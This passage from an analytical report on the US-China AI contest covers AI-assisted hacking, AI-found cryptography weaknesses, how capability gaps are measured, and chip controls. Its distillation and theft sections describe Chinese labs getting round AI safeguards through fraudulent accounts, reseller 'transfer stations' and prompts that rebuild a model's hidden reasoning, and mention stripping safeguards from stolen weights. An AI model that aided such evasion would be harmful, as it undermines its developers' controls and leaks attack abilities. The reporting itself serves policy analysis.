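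The hackers could use the American model, so the technology gap between the United States and China did not protect the victims. The gap did allow Anthropic to see the requests, close the accounts and warn the targets. If the group had run an equally good open-weight model on its own machines, no American company would have seen the requests.

### Mythos and the Five Eyes warning

The hackers of 2025 relied mostly on existing tools. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was much better at finding new flaws. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious ones, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. At the time of the announcement, more than 99 percent of the flaws it had found had not yet been fully patched.

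Anthropic limited its Mythos model to about 40 organizations, arguing that the model's offensive abilities were too dangerous for a broad release. Some observers were skeptical of this reasoning, according to The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*. Two sources told Axios that the NSA was also using the model, even though its parent department, the Pentagon, was trying to block Anthropic as a supplier. In effect, a private company had decided who could search for software flaws first. This gave banks and software makers a head start on repairs, but an agency that also spies could use it to collect flaws.

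Such a head start ends when others have similar models. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was close. "The timeline is not years, it is months," the agencies wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Officials told Axios that the rapid progress of cheaper Chinese and Japanese models was one reason for the urgency. The agencies urged executives to make sure their defenses would work during a real incident, and to use AI to strengthen them. The warning was about what attackers would soon be able to do, which is easier to predict than whether any government would choose to do it.

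### The cryptography findings of late 2026

Most secure communication starts with public-key encryption, which lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key even if someone is eavesdropping. It relies on mathematical problems that are easy in one direction and hard in the other. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but if each has hundreds of digits, no published method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a reasonable time. RSA, one of the oldest public-key systems, depends on this problem, and many newer systems depend on a problem involving elliptic curves. Nobody has proved that either problem is hard. In September, Pimpale (2026) warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that AI-powered mathematics might break such systems.

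A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems, though nobody has built one. Governments have therefore begun moving to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on other problems. Many of these involve lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. A typical problem is to find the grid point closest to a given position, which is easy on graph paper but extremely hard in 500 dimensions.

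On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published lattice results found by one of its models. They include a quantum attack on certain "structured" lattices, whose extra symmetry makes encryption faster. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, writes in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that the attack would need astronomical quantum computing resources to threaten systems now in use. She adds that the results do not improve the known attacks by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems. Anthropic also saw no practical consequences for today's security, but said the results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The NSA has announced no plan to give up ML-KEM, one of the affected standards, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic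 cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026).

On December 2 the NSA and two other American cybersecurity offices confirmed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. But in a separate notice that day, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the NSA called the discoveries and quantum computing together a "significant threat" and told owners of the government's most sensitive systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. The two messages are consistent if the danger is some years away and the move takes just as long. Eight technology companies backed the call. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto) quotes Edoardo Persichetti, who researches mathematical cryptography,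 as saying that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

Officials did not say which systems were affected, so experts guessed, and Soghoian collected some of their guesses. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing, without saying from whom, and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a well-known cryptography library, inferred from the algorithms the NSA wanted removed that ordinary computers might be able to attack common 256-bit elliptic curves. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusts that one of these curves was "broken", a word cryptographers also use for attacks that are far too slow to carry out. The NSA did not say in its guidance that the listed algorithms are weak, and Matishak and Martin report that it even suggested RSA with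 larger keys as a stopgap. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reports that experts said there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption.

On December 3 The New York Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. The request reportedly limited any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. Neither the NSA nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied the request by the next day, according to Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.

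The two companies gave their own account in a joint statement on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had promptly told the government. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, do not affect the American post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They did not mention a request to pause or announce a pause.

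The next day, Axios published a fuller account, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). VandeHei reports that at least three companies had told the government they were making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics, though Google was less involved than the other two. They have not cracked encryption, he writes, but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the research.

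On December 8 the NSA disputed the reports and said that it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). That statement may be consistent with the request, since an agency could ask a few companies to pause one line of research and still truthfully say that it wasn't slowing AI as a whole. The government and the companies have both confirmed that the weaknesses exist, but only unnamed sources have described the request to pause or claimed that more computing power might be enough to break encryption. The severity of the weaknesses is still secret.

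### The argument over a pause

A pause would be a form of restraint meant to keep a dangerous result away from rivals rather than to reassure them. If a method needs only computing power to become a working attack, anyone who steals it can continue from where the lab stopped. Confining the work to a few people leaves fewer accounts and laptops to steal from. Even a two-year pause would help if operators of the most important systems changed their encryption during that time.

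Goldwasser agrees that researchers should be careful about what they disclose, and welcomes closer coordination with security agencies. But she distinguishes this from slowing discovery itself. She argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of labs, and that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her in their statement and add that American labs "are not the only research labs." The companies have an obvious interest in avoiding restrictions, and Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but these interests don't make the argument wrong.

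Her best evidence is that two companies found weaknesses separately. If two could do it, a third probably can. It is weaker evidence of how soon, since OpenAI and Anthropic have similar methods and far more computing power than Chinese labs. The government's warning has also made the search easier for other researchers, who now know there is something to find. Within days, Valsorda published a guess about where to look.

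A pause in research on breaking encryption would also stop the search for weaknesses in the post-quantum standards that everyone is being told to adopt. If those standards have a serious flaw, it would be much better to find it before the world has moved to them.

A small team working with the NSA would still be doing research, but Beijing would have reason to suspect that it was building a code-breaking weapon, because reading foreign communications is part of the NSA's job. Soghoian asks whether the agency had already found these weaknesses and kept them for its own use. Only people with access to classified information can answer that. The public warning is some evidence that Washington has now put protection first, because rivals can also use it to replace the encryption that the NSA would like to break.

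On balance, a short pause makes sense if governments and companies use the time to replace old encryption. Otherwise, it mostly postpones the problem and gives rivals time to catch up.

### Stored traffic and the date of a break

New encryption protects only the messages people send after installing it. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. This works because two computers usually use public-key encryption to agree on a key, then encrypt the conversation with a faster cipher using that key. If an eavesdropper records both steps and a way to break the first appears ten years later, the eavesdropper can recover the key and read the whole conversation.

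Many secrets are still worth knowing after ten years, such as the design of a submarine or the name of a source who still works in a ministry. AI also makes old recordings more useful, because an intelligence service that suddenly gained access to a decade of foreign messages could use it to translate and sort them.

The mathematician Michele Mosca gave a rule for judging whether encrypted data is at risk. Some of the data is exposed if the number of years it must stay secret, plus the number of years it will take to replace the encryption, is more than the number of years until someone can break the old encryption. Suppose data must stay secret for 15 years, replacement takes 7, and a rival can break the old encryption 10 years from now. The total is 22, which is more than 10. A message sent at the end of year 7 has to stay secret until year 22, but a rival who recorded it can read it in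 year 10.

Replacing everything today would help but would not solve the problem. Messages must stay secret for 15 years, so a break in year 10 would put at risk those sent from five years ago until the replacement is finished in year 7, a total of 12 years of traffic. Each year saved on the replacement removes one year from that total, but nothing can protect the past five years of messages if a rival has already recorded them.

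Matishak and Martin report that President Trump's executive order of June 2026 gave American agencies until 2035 to finish the move. On that schedule, data that must stay secret for 15 years is fully safe only if nobody can break the old encryption before 2050. The most valuable systems have until 2030 to replace the methods they use to agree on keys, and until 2031 to replace their digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program. Signatures are less urgent because a forged one is useless to an attacker once computers have stopped accepting that kind, whereas messages recorded earlier can still be decrypted once the old encryption is broken.

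The new findings make these dates look late. America's standards agency, NIST, has promised a faster timetable for retiring the old methods, according to Soghoian. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Governments will find this harder because they own so much equipment that lasts for decades. The NSA warns that some of what they buy today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*).

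If states learned to break a form of encryption, the capability gap between them would depend partly on what each had already recorded. A great power that had tapped cables for years could read a rival's old diplomatic and military messages all at once. A small state with the same code-breaking method but no recordings could read only what others were still sending with that encryption.

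## How large the gap is between American and Chinese AI, and who can tell

How long the United States can keep a lead in hacking or code-breaking depends partly on how far behind Chinese models are. The state-run newspaper China Daily reported in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that the difference in performance had shrunk to around 3 percent by October, the lowest on record. Seven weeks later, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. These claims are compatible, since the first measures performance and the second forecasts a time lag.

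The forecast came amid new trouble at Chinese labs. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Z.ai, a Beijing company, had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but fell behind schedule. Its rival Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to computing power abroad.

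Any estimate of the gap in months depends heavily on release dates. If a lab's new model is five months behind the best American one when it comes out, and the lab releases nothing else for six months, the lab is 11 months behind just before its next release. The gap for China as a whole varies less because China has so many labs. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, while the frontier is largely a contest among three American ones.

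### Counting the lag in months

Most estimates that give the gap in months measure how long ago the best American model was as good as the best Chinese model is now. Epoch AI, a research group, calculates this using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from dozens of benchmarks (fixed sets of problems used to compare models) into one score. On this index, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. A typical score is uncertain by about three points in either direction. Epoch AI also calculates that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, so three points equal two or three months of progress.

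That average predates Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on July 16, 2026. Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) the next day. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also wrote that China had caught up, contradicting the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), puts Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the US frontier on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index, where its score was preliminary. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index consists of short programming problems and tasks for AI agents, at which Kimi K3 is good. It led every other model at building web pages, but on FrontierMath, a set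 of very hard mathematics problems, it scored below a seven-month-old OpenAI model. Moonshot, Kimi K3's developer, had published results on 35 benchmarks, none of which tested hacking or work with very long documents.

Later scores support the longer lag. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from an American think tank, gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a score of 163 on Epoch's index and Kimi K3 a score of 158. At 14 points a year, that five-point gap is a little over four months. *On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* reports that the model's preliminary score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend, so Kimi K3 looks more like steady progress than a sudden leap.

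An agency that already has Mythos and wants to know how long its advantage will last needs to know how long China will take to match today's best American model. By extending the Chinese trend, scaling01 estimated that a Chinese model would reach Mythos Preview's score around March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. The same trend lines put the current lag at six months. The wait is longer than the lag partly because American scores have been rising faster than Chinese ones. The wait would change if American labs slowed down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out that some of China's capability comes from American chips and models, which the next section covers.

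The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes half the time. METR, an organization that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the leader's time horizon is about 4.7 times as long as that of a rival eight months behind. If the leader's model can do a 40-hour task, the rival's can do one of about eight and a half hours. If time horizons doubled only every seven months, the leader's would be about 2.2 times as long with the same lag.

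### How the American government tests Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, measures the ability of AI models using item response theory, which psychologists developed to estimate how good students are and how hard exam questions are from the same set of answers. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), which is one half when ability equals difficulty. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then rescales them so that 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of success by ten.

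In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had seen. The model scored 800 points, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. This 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times those of DeepSeek's model. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93 percent of the time. If the task is easy enough that DeepSeek's model solves it 95 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 99.6 percent of the time. A benchmark full of easy tasks would therefore show almost no gap between the two models.

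CAISI expressed the gap in months by finding the American model with the closest score, GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek estimated that it was three to six months behind. On the benchmarks it chose to publish, its model looked about level with American models that were two months old.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. CAISI committed to its list of tests before it had any results, and included some whose questions are not public. One of these is PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in a different programming language. GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent on it and DeepSeek's model scored 44 percent. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, they scored 96 and 90 percent. Companies can train on public questions, sometimes by accident, which makes their models look better than they are. The science questions may also be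 too easy to separate the two models.

CAISI may also be biased, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which runs American export controls on chips. It gave all the models the same simple agent software and limited how much text they could use, and such choices can favor one model over another. But it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check its setup. It also reported that DeepSeek's model was cheaper to run than the closest American one on five of seven tests, which it probably would have left out if it only wanted to make China look weak.

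CAISI found a smaller lag in its next test. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, was about as capable as an American model from the previous December. In hacking it matched one from February, a lag of four months. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's programming ability between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on PortBench it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

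For released models in the summer of 2026, the best supported estimate is a lag of four to six months, because CAISI's and Epoch's methods give similar answers. But a single score can hide a wider gap in one skill, and an intelligence agency would care more about hacking than about the average. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 percent on one set of competition mathematics problems, close to GPT-5.5's perfect score, but CAISI estimated that it could solve only 32 percent of a set of hacking challenges, against 71 percent for GPT-5.5.

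### Why percentages mislead

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, put the gap at 2.7 percent in March 2026, based on votes on a website called Arena. Visitors to the site ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players, on a scale where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. The best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one had 1,464, a 39-point difference that gives the American model about a 56 percent chance of winning a vote between the two.

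This is a small lead, but "2.7 percent" describes it poorly. That figure is 39 divided by 1,464, and the rating scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, visitors would choose as before, but the gap would fall to 1.6 percent. The votes also measure which answers people like, so they can miss differences in ability. Someone who asks for a polite email may see no difference between two models even if only one of them can hack into a bank.

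Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, also calculated the gap as a percentage, and found that the Chinese shortfall in performance had narrowed from 9 percent in May to 6 percent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Another problem with percentages based on test scores is that they shrink as both models approach the top mark. On CAISI's science questions, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's model were only six percentage points apart, but DeepSeek's made two and a half times as many mistakes.

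### The gap in hacking

The best public evidence on hacking, an ability that spies would use, comes from a joint test by British and American government institutes. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two trials. In the first, models had to turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser into working attacks. The strongest American models were able to run arbitrary code in about 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. In the second, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the strongest American models reached step 28 or 29.

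Average success rates can understate how useful the weaker model is to an attacker. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best American models did so in six or seven of ten. If each attempt has a one in ten chance, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker can easily try again against a poorly defended company, so the weaker model may be good enough. Against a well-guarded ministry, the first failed attempt could raise the alarm. The simulated network had no defenders, so the test can't measure how any of these models would do against such a target.

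The gap also depends on which task one measures. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, a month after Kimi K3. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that, by the company's own figures, the model scored 84.5 percent at finding and confirming software flaws, just ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8. It scored 54.4 percent at building working attacks, against 78.0 for Mythos 5. A government could use either model to help repair its own software, but would much prefer the American one for breaking into a rival's.

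### What no public test measures

Benchmarks cover only the models that outsiders can use. Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, so anyone who measured the gap in March would have missed the strongest American model. In July, scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were again holding back better models. Chinese labs have unreleased models too. GLM-5.5, with about three trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), was still in training in November. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a government gets to use such models before the public does or learns of them only when everyone else does.

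Benchmark scores also don't measure computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that a lab with less of it can run fewer experiments, train smaller models and serve fewer users. An intelligence agency could use computing power to run thousands of copies of a model on one problem. Suppose two states have models that score equally on every benchmark, and each wants to search a million files of software for flaws, at one hour per file. A state that can run 100,000 copies finishes in ten hours. A state that can run 5,000 needs more than eight days, by which time the other may have patched or exploited the flaws it found.

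Many intelligence tasks have no public test. No benchmark measures how well a model ranks intercepted calls in a regional dialect, or notices that a source's latest report is too similar to the previous ones. An agency can test models, including Chinese open-weight ones, on its own secret material, but it can't test a version that a Chinese ministry has trained further on secret files. These omissions probably make the American lead in computing power look smaller than it is, but nobody outside the two governments can say which way they distort the comparison for intelligence work.

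### The bomber gap and the missile gap

The United States has badly misjudged a rival's technology before. At an air show near Moscow in July 1955, ten new Bison bombers reportedly flew past the foreign guests, circled out of sight and returned with eight more, so observers thought they had seen 28. American analysts combined such sightings with guesses about Soviet factory output and predicted that the Soviet Union would have about 800 long-range bombers by 1960. Congress gave the Air Force more money for bombers than President Eisenhower had requested. U-2 spy planes began photographing Soviet airfields in July 1956, and the photographs showed far fewer bombers than the estimates implied. In 1960 the Soviet Union had fewer than 200.

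In the late 1950s, Americans worried that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in missiles. It launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles within about five years, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. In September 1961, after analysts had studied the first good satellite photographs, the agencies cut their estimate of the current force to between 10 and 25 launchers. The real number was probably four, and the United States already had dozens, so the gap was in America's favor.

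In both cases the analysts had seen a few real weapons and had a reasonable idea of what Soviet industry could build, but they wrongly assumed that it would build as many as it could. Analysts could easily make the same mistake with AI. A ministry may have access to a good model and enough chips to run thousands of copies, but this doesn't show that its spies use it.

Photographs settled both arguments because bombers and missile launchers are large and stand outdoors. The closest equivalent in AI is the release of a model's weights. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so it didn't have to trust Z.ai's description. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, American agencies would know less about them, even if the gap stayed the same. China can't examine the leading American models this way because their weights are private.

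### The surprise over DeepSeek

A state can also miss public information. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, and the news soon wiped $1 trillion off American technology stocks. Gul writes that hardly anyone had heard of the company before. But in December, four weeks before the shock, it had released V3, the model underlying R1, for anyone to try, along with a public technical paper that explained how it had trained the model cheaply.

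People who dismissed Chinese labs in 2024 were wrong, but many people then wrongly concluded from R1 that the American lead was about to disappear. By SCSP's reading of Epoch's index, the gap between the two countries' best models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about three when R1 came out, then widened to about nine by November 2025.

Chinese models also come from companies that an intelligence service might miss if it followed only the well-known labs. DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund. Meituan, a food-delivery company, entered the field in June 2026 with LongCat 2.0, which it trained entirely on Chinese chips. By the end of the month, LongCat was among the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between models from many companies.

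The CIA's growing collection on foreign technology should help most with what benchmarks don't measure, such as an unreleased model, a hidden data center or a ministry's plans for using them. It wouldn't have helped much in predicting the DeepSeek shock, for which the government needed more people who read Chinese technical papers and could tell which ones mattered.

### Chinese misreadings of American AI

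Chinese analysts have also made mistakes. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Elsa Kania, who studies the Chinese military, wrote in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) that the match had deeply impressed Chinese strategists, who held seminars on what it meant for command in war. Some Chinese military researchers seem to have seen AlphaGo as a display of American state power, although there is no sign that the Pentagon had any part in it.

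The mistake makes a rival look more united than it is, though it is understandable in a country where the government can demand a company's help. A Chinese officer who had counted all of Google's research as American military strength would have had to revise that estimate when Google left Project Maven.

Americans can make the same mistake about China by treating every Chinese lab as an arm of the military, when the evidence differs by company. SCSP found documented government use or research involving DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen, but only indirect ties for Moonshot and MiniMax.

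### Who has reason to exaggerate

During the missile gap, the Air Force, which would get most of the money for American missiles, gave the highest estimates of Soviet missiles. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds, gave much lower ones. Most of the officials may have believed their own numbers, since the evidence was thin enough to support a wide range of estimates and each service found its own reading the most natural.

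AI companies also have an interest in how large the gap appears. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic urged Washington to tighten export controls, saying that Chinese rivals were closing the gap fast by training on American models without permission. A shrinking lead makes that request more urgent, and the controls would also hurt Anthropic's competitors. But Anthropic also has to persuade customers that its models are worth a higher price than Chinese ones, which is easier if the lead is large. Chinese labs want customers too, so they publish the benchmarks on which they do best. For the Chinese government, looking strong may impress rivals, as Khrushchev hoped, but it also gives Washington a reason to restrict more chips.

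Supporters of export controls can argue that a wide gap shows the controls are working and should stay, or that a narrow gap shows the United States needs stricter ones. Opponents can also use either finding to argue against controls. An official who hears an estimate from either side should therefore ask what result would have changed the speaker's mind.

People also understate rivals out of disbelief. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), an analyst who follows open-weight models closely admits to some "denial" about Chinese ones, because American companies have far more resources and still can't pull away. Intelligence agencies have a stronger reason to overstate rivals. An agency can expect a public inquiry if it fails to warn of a new weapon, but it usually escapes blame if it warns of one that never appears, and the warning may have won it a larger budget.

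## How a lead is lost and how states try to keep it

A country can catch up in AI by doing its own research or by acquiring what the leader has made. A Chinese lab can read an American paper, download a model, train on another model's answers, steal its weights, hire the people who built it, or obtain the chips it runs on. These routes differ in how fast they are and what the lab still lacks afterwards.

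### Published research and open-weight models

Publishing a method lets anyone start using it the same day. In 2017, for example, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. But a follower still needs chips, data and skilled engineers to make the method work at a large scale, and doing so often takes months.

American labs now publish much less, but secrecy does not protect a method for long, because rivals can see from the product what is possible. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but did not explain how it was trained. A little over four months later DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, and described its own method in a paper that American labs could also read.

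When a developer releases a model's weights openly, rivals can have the finished model within hours, and the developer can't take it back. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool on an early version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company couldn't enforce them on a copy running in Beijing. Someone who downloads a model still lacks the training data and the methods for building its successor. The best open-weight models are now Chinese, so open releases probably transfer more capability out of China than into it.

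### Distillation

To distill a model, a lab sends it many questions, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. If the questions are programming problems, the lab can run each answer automatically and discard those that fail. Answers that include the reasoning are the most valuable, because the lab's model learns the steps as well as the result. American companies therefore hide much of their models' reasoning. Chinese labs have tried to get around this by asking a model to imagine and describe the reasoning behind an answer it has already given, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

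The answers are cheap. Companies charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. At $25 per million tokens, ten billion tokens would cost $250,000.

Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held about 16 million exchanges with Claude through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Few of the accounts stand out individually, so a company has to look for accounts that act together. OpenAI made a similar complaint the same month. Just Security argues that the US government has its own reason to act, which is to keep the models' abilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems.

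On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, of systematically distilling American AI models. Moonshot allegedly used 18 American models, including Claude Fable 5, for its Kimi models, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The agencies described a gray market of resellers, called "transfer stations", that hide where requests come from. They also described systems that automatically switch to another route when a company blocks one. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying that Beijing ordered them.

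A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns* reports that the embassy had called a White House accusation in April "pure slander". The agencies acknowledge that distillation is common and often legitimate, and American AI companies themselves face lawsuits from authors and artists who say the companies trained on their work without permission.

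The agencies also wrote that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. This is harder to establish than the campaigns themselves, because American companies can see the requests that reach them but not what a Chinese lab does with the answers. Anthropic attributed about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, although DeepSeek had the stronger models. The agencies fairly object that DeepSeek's training cost figure of $5.6 million leaves out the distilled data, but DeepSeek had said that the figure covered only the final training run. At ordinary prices the data would have added little to the figure, which also leaves out the larger cost of the American research that made the answers good.

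A lab that distills still needs its own strong model to start from, and the resulting model may be weak on anything the lab didn't ask the original model about. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, called this a fragile foundation in the April memo covered in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A lab also can't distill answers that the original model refuses to give. American companies try to block requests for working attacks, which may partly explain why Kimi K3 was so good at programming but built none in the British and American test.

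Kratsios promised to share intelligence on the campaigns with American companies. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubts that this will frighten Chinese labs. The agencies have since suggested a harsher measure, in which companies would secretly give slightly altered answers to users they suspect. The Next Web points out that an honest customer under suspicion would get worse answers and have no way to know.

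### Stolen weights and departing staff

A thief who steals a model's weights gets all of its abilities at once, including those the company blocks, and can take a model that the company hasn't released. The file is easy to move. A model with three trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up three terabytes. That fits on one ordinary hard drive, and a connection of one gigabit per second can copy it in under seven hours. The thief can then remove the safeguards with a little more training, or search the model for weaknesses to use against its American users. But running many copies requires many chips, and the weights don't include the method for training the next model.

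The best documented theft involved papers rather than model weights. In January 2026 a jury convicted Leon Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied over 2,000 confidential pages about Google's AI work while quietly setting up his own company in China. Feith, a fellow at the Hudson Institute think tank, asks what companies and the government changed after the case in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, his testimony to the House Intelligence Committee. He wants the government to share classified warnings with the labs and help them vet staff, because no private company can match a foreign intelligence service alone.

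Former officials told the same committee on July 21, 2026, that the government had been slow to respond. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier AI companies. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, blamed the shift to counterterrorism after September 11, which drew resources away from tracking Chinese spies in American firms. The White House has told security agencies to help protect advanced AI but has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one for quantum research, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026).

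Most researchers who change employers steal nothing, but what they remember, including which expensive experiments failed, can save the new employer months. They can't take their old employer's computing power with them. Government attempts to stop this loss of knowledge can make it worse. In 1950 the United States began to suspect Qian Xuesen, a leading rocket scientist at Caltech, of being a communist. After five years under restrictions he went to China, where he led the development of its first ballistic missiles.

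### What the chip controls restrict

Followers lack chips whichever of these routes they take, so the United States tries to keep its lead mainly by limiting access to chips. Since October 2022 it has restricted exports of advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China. The rules also cover many foreign chips made with American technology, including those that Taiwanese factories produce for Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips. Since November 2023, Chinese-owned companies have needed a license for these chips even outside China.

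The rules have changed direction several times since then. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that also covered some model weights. The Trump administration said in May that it wouldn't enforce the rule. It also blocked the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, in April, then reversed that decision in July. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* loosened the rules further. Officials would now review license applications for the H200, a much stronger chip, case by case instead of presuming they would refuse them. Sellers had to show that American customers had enough supply, have the chips tested in the United States, and guard against unauthorized remote use, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy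 for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation, stayed off limits.

These changes left gaps in the controls. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese companies may have bought Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia after officials stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, the Commerce Department reminded exporters on May 31, 2026, that the 2023 requirement still applied to such subsidiaries. Chinese companies could also rent the same chips in foreign data centers, because the controls covered shipping chips but not using them over the internet.

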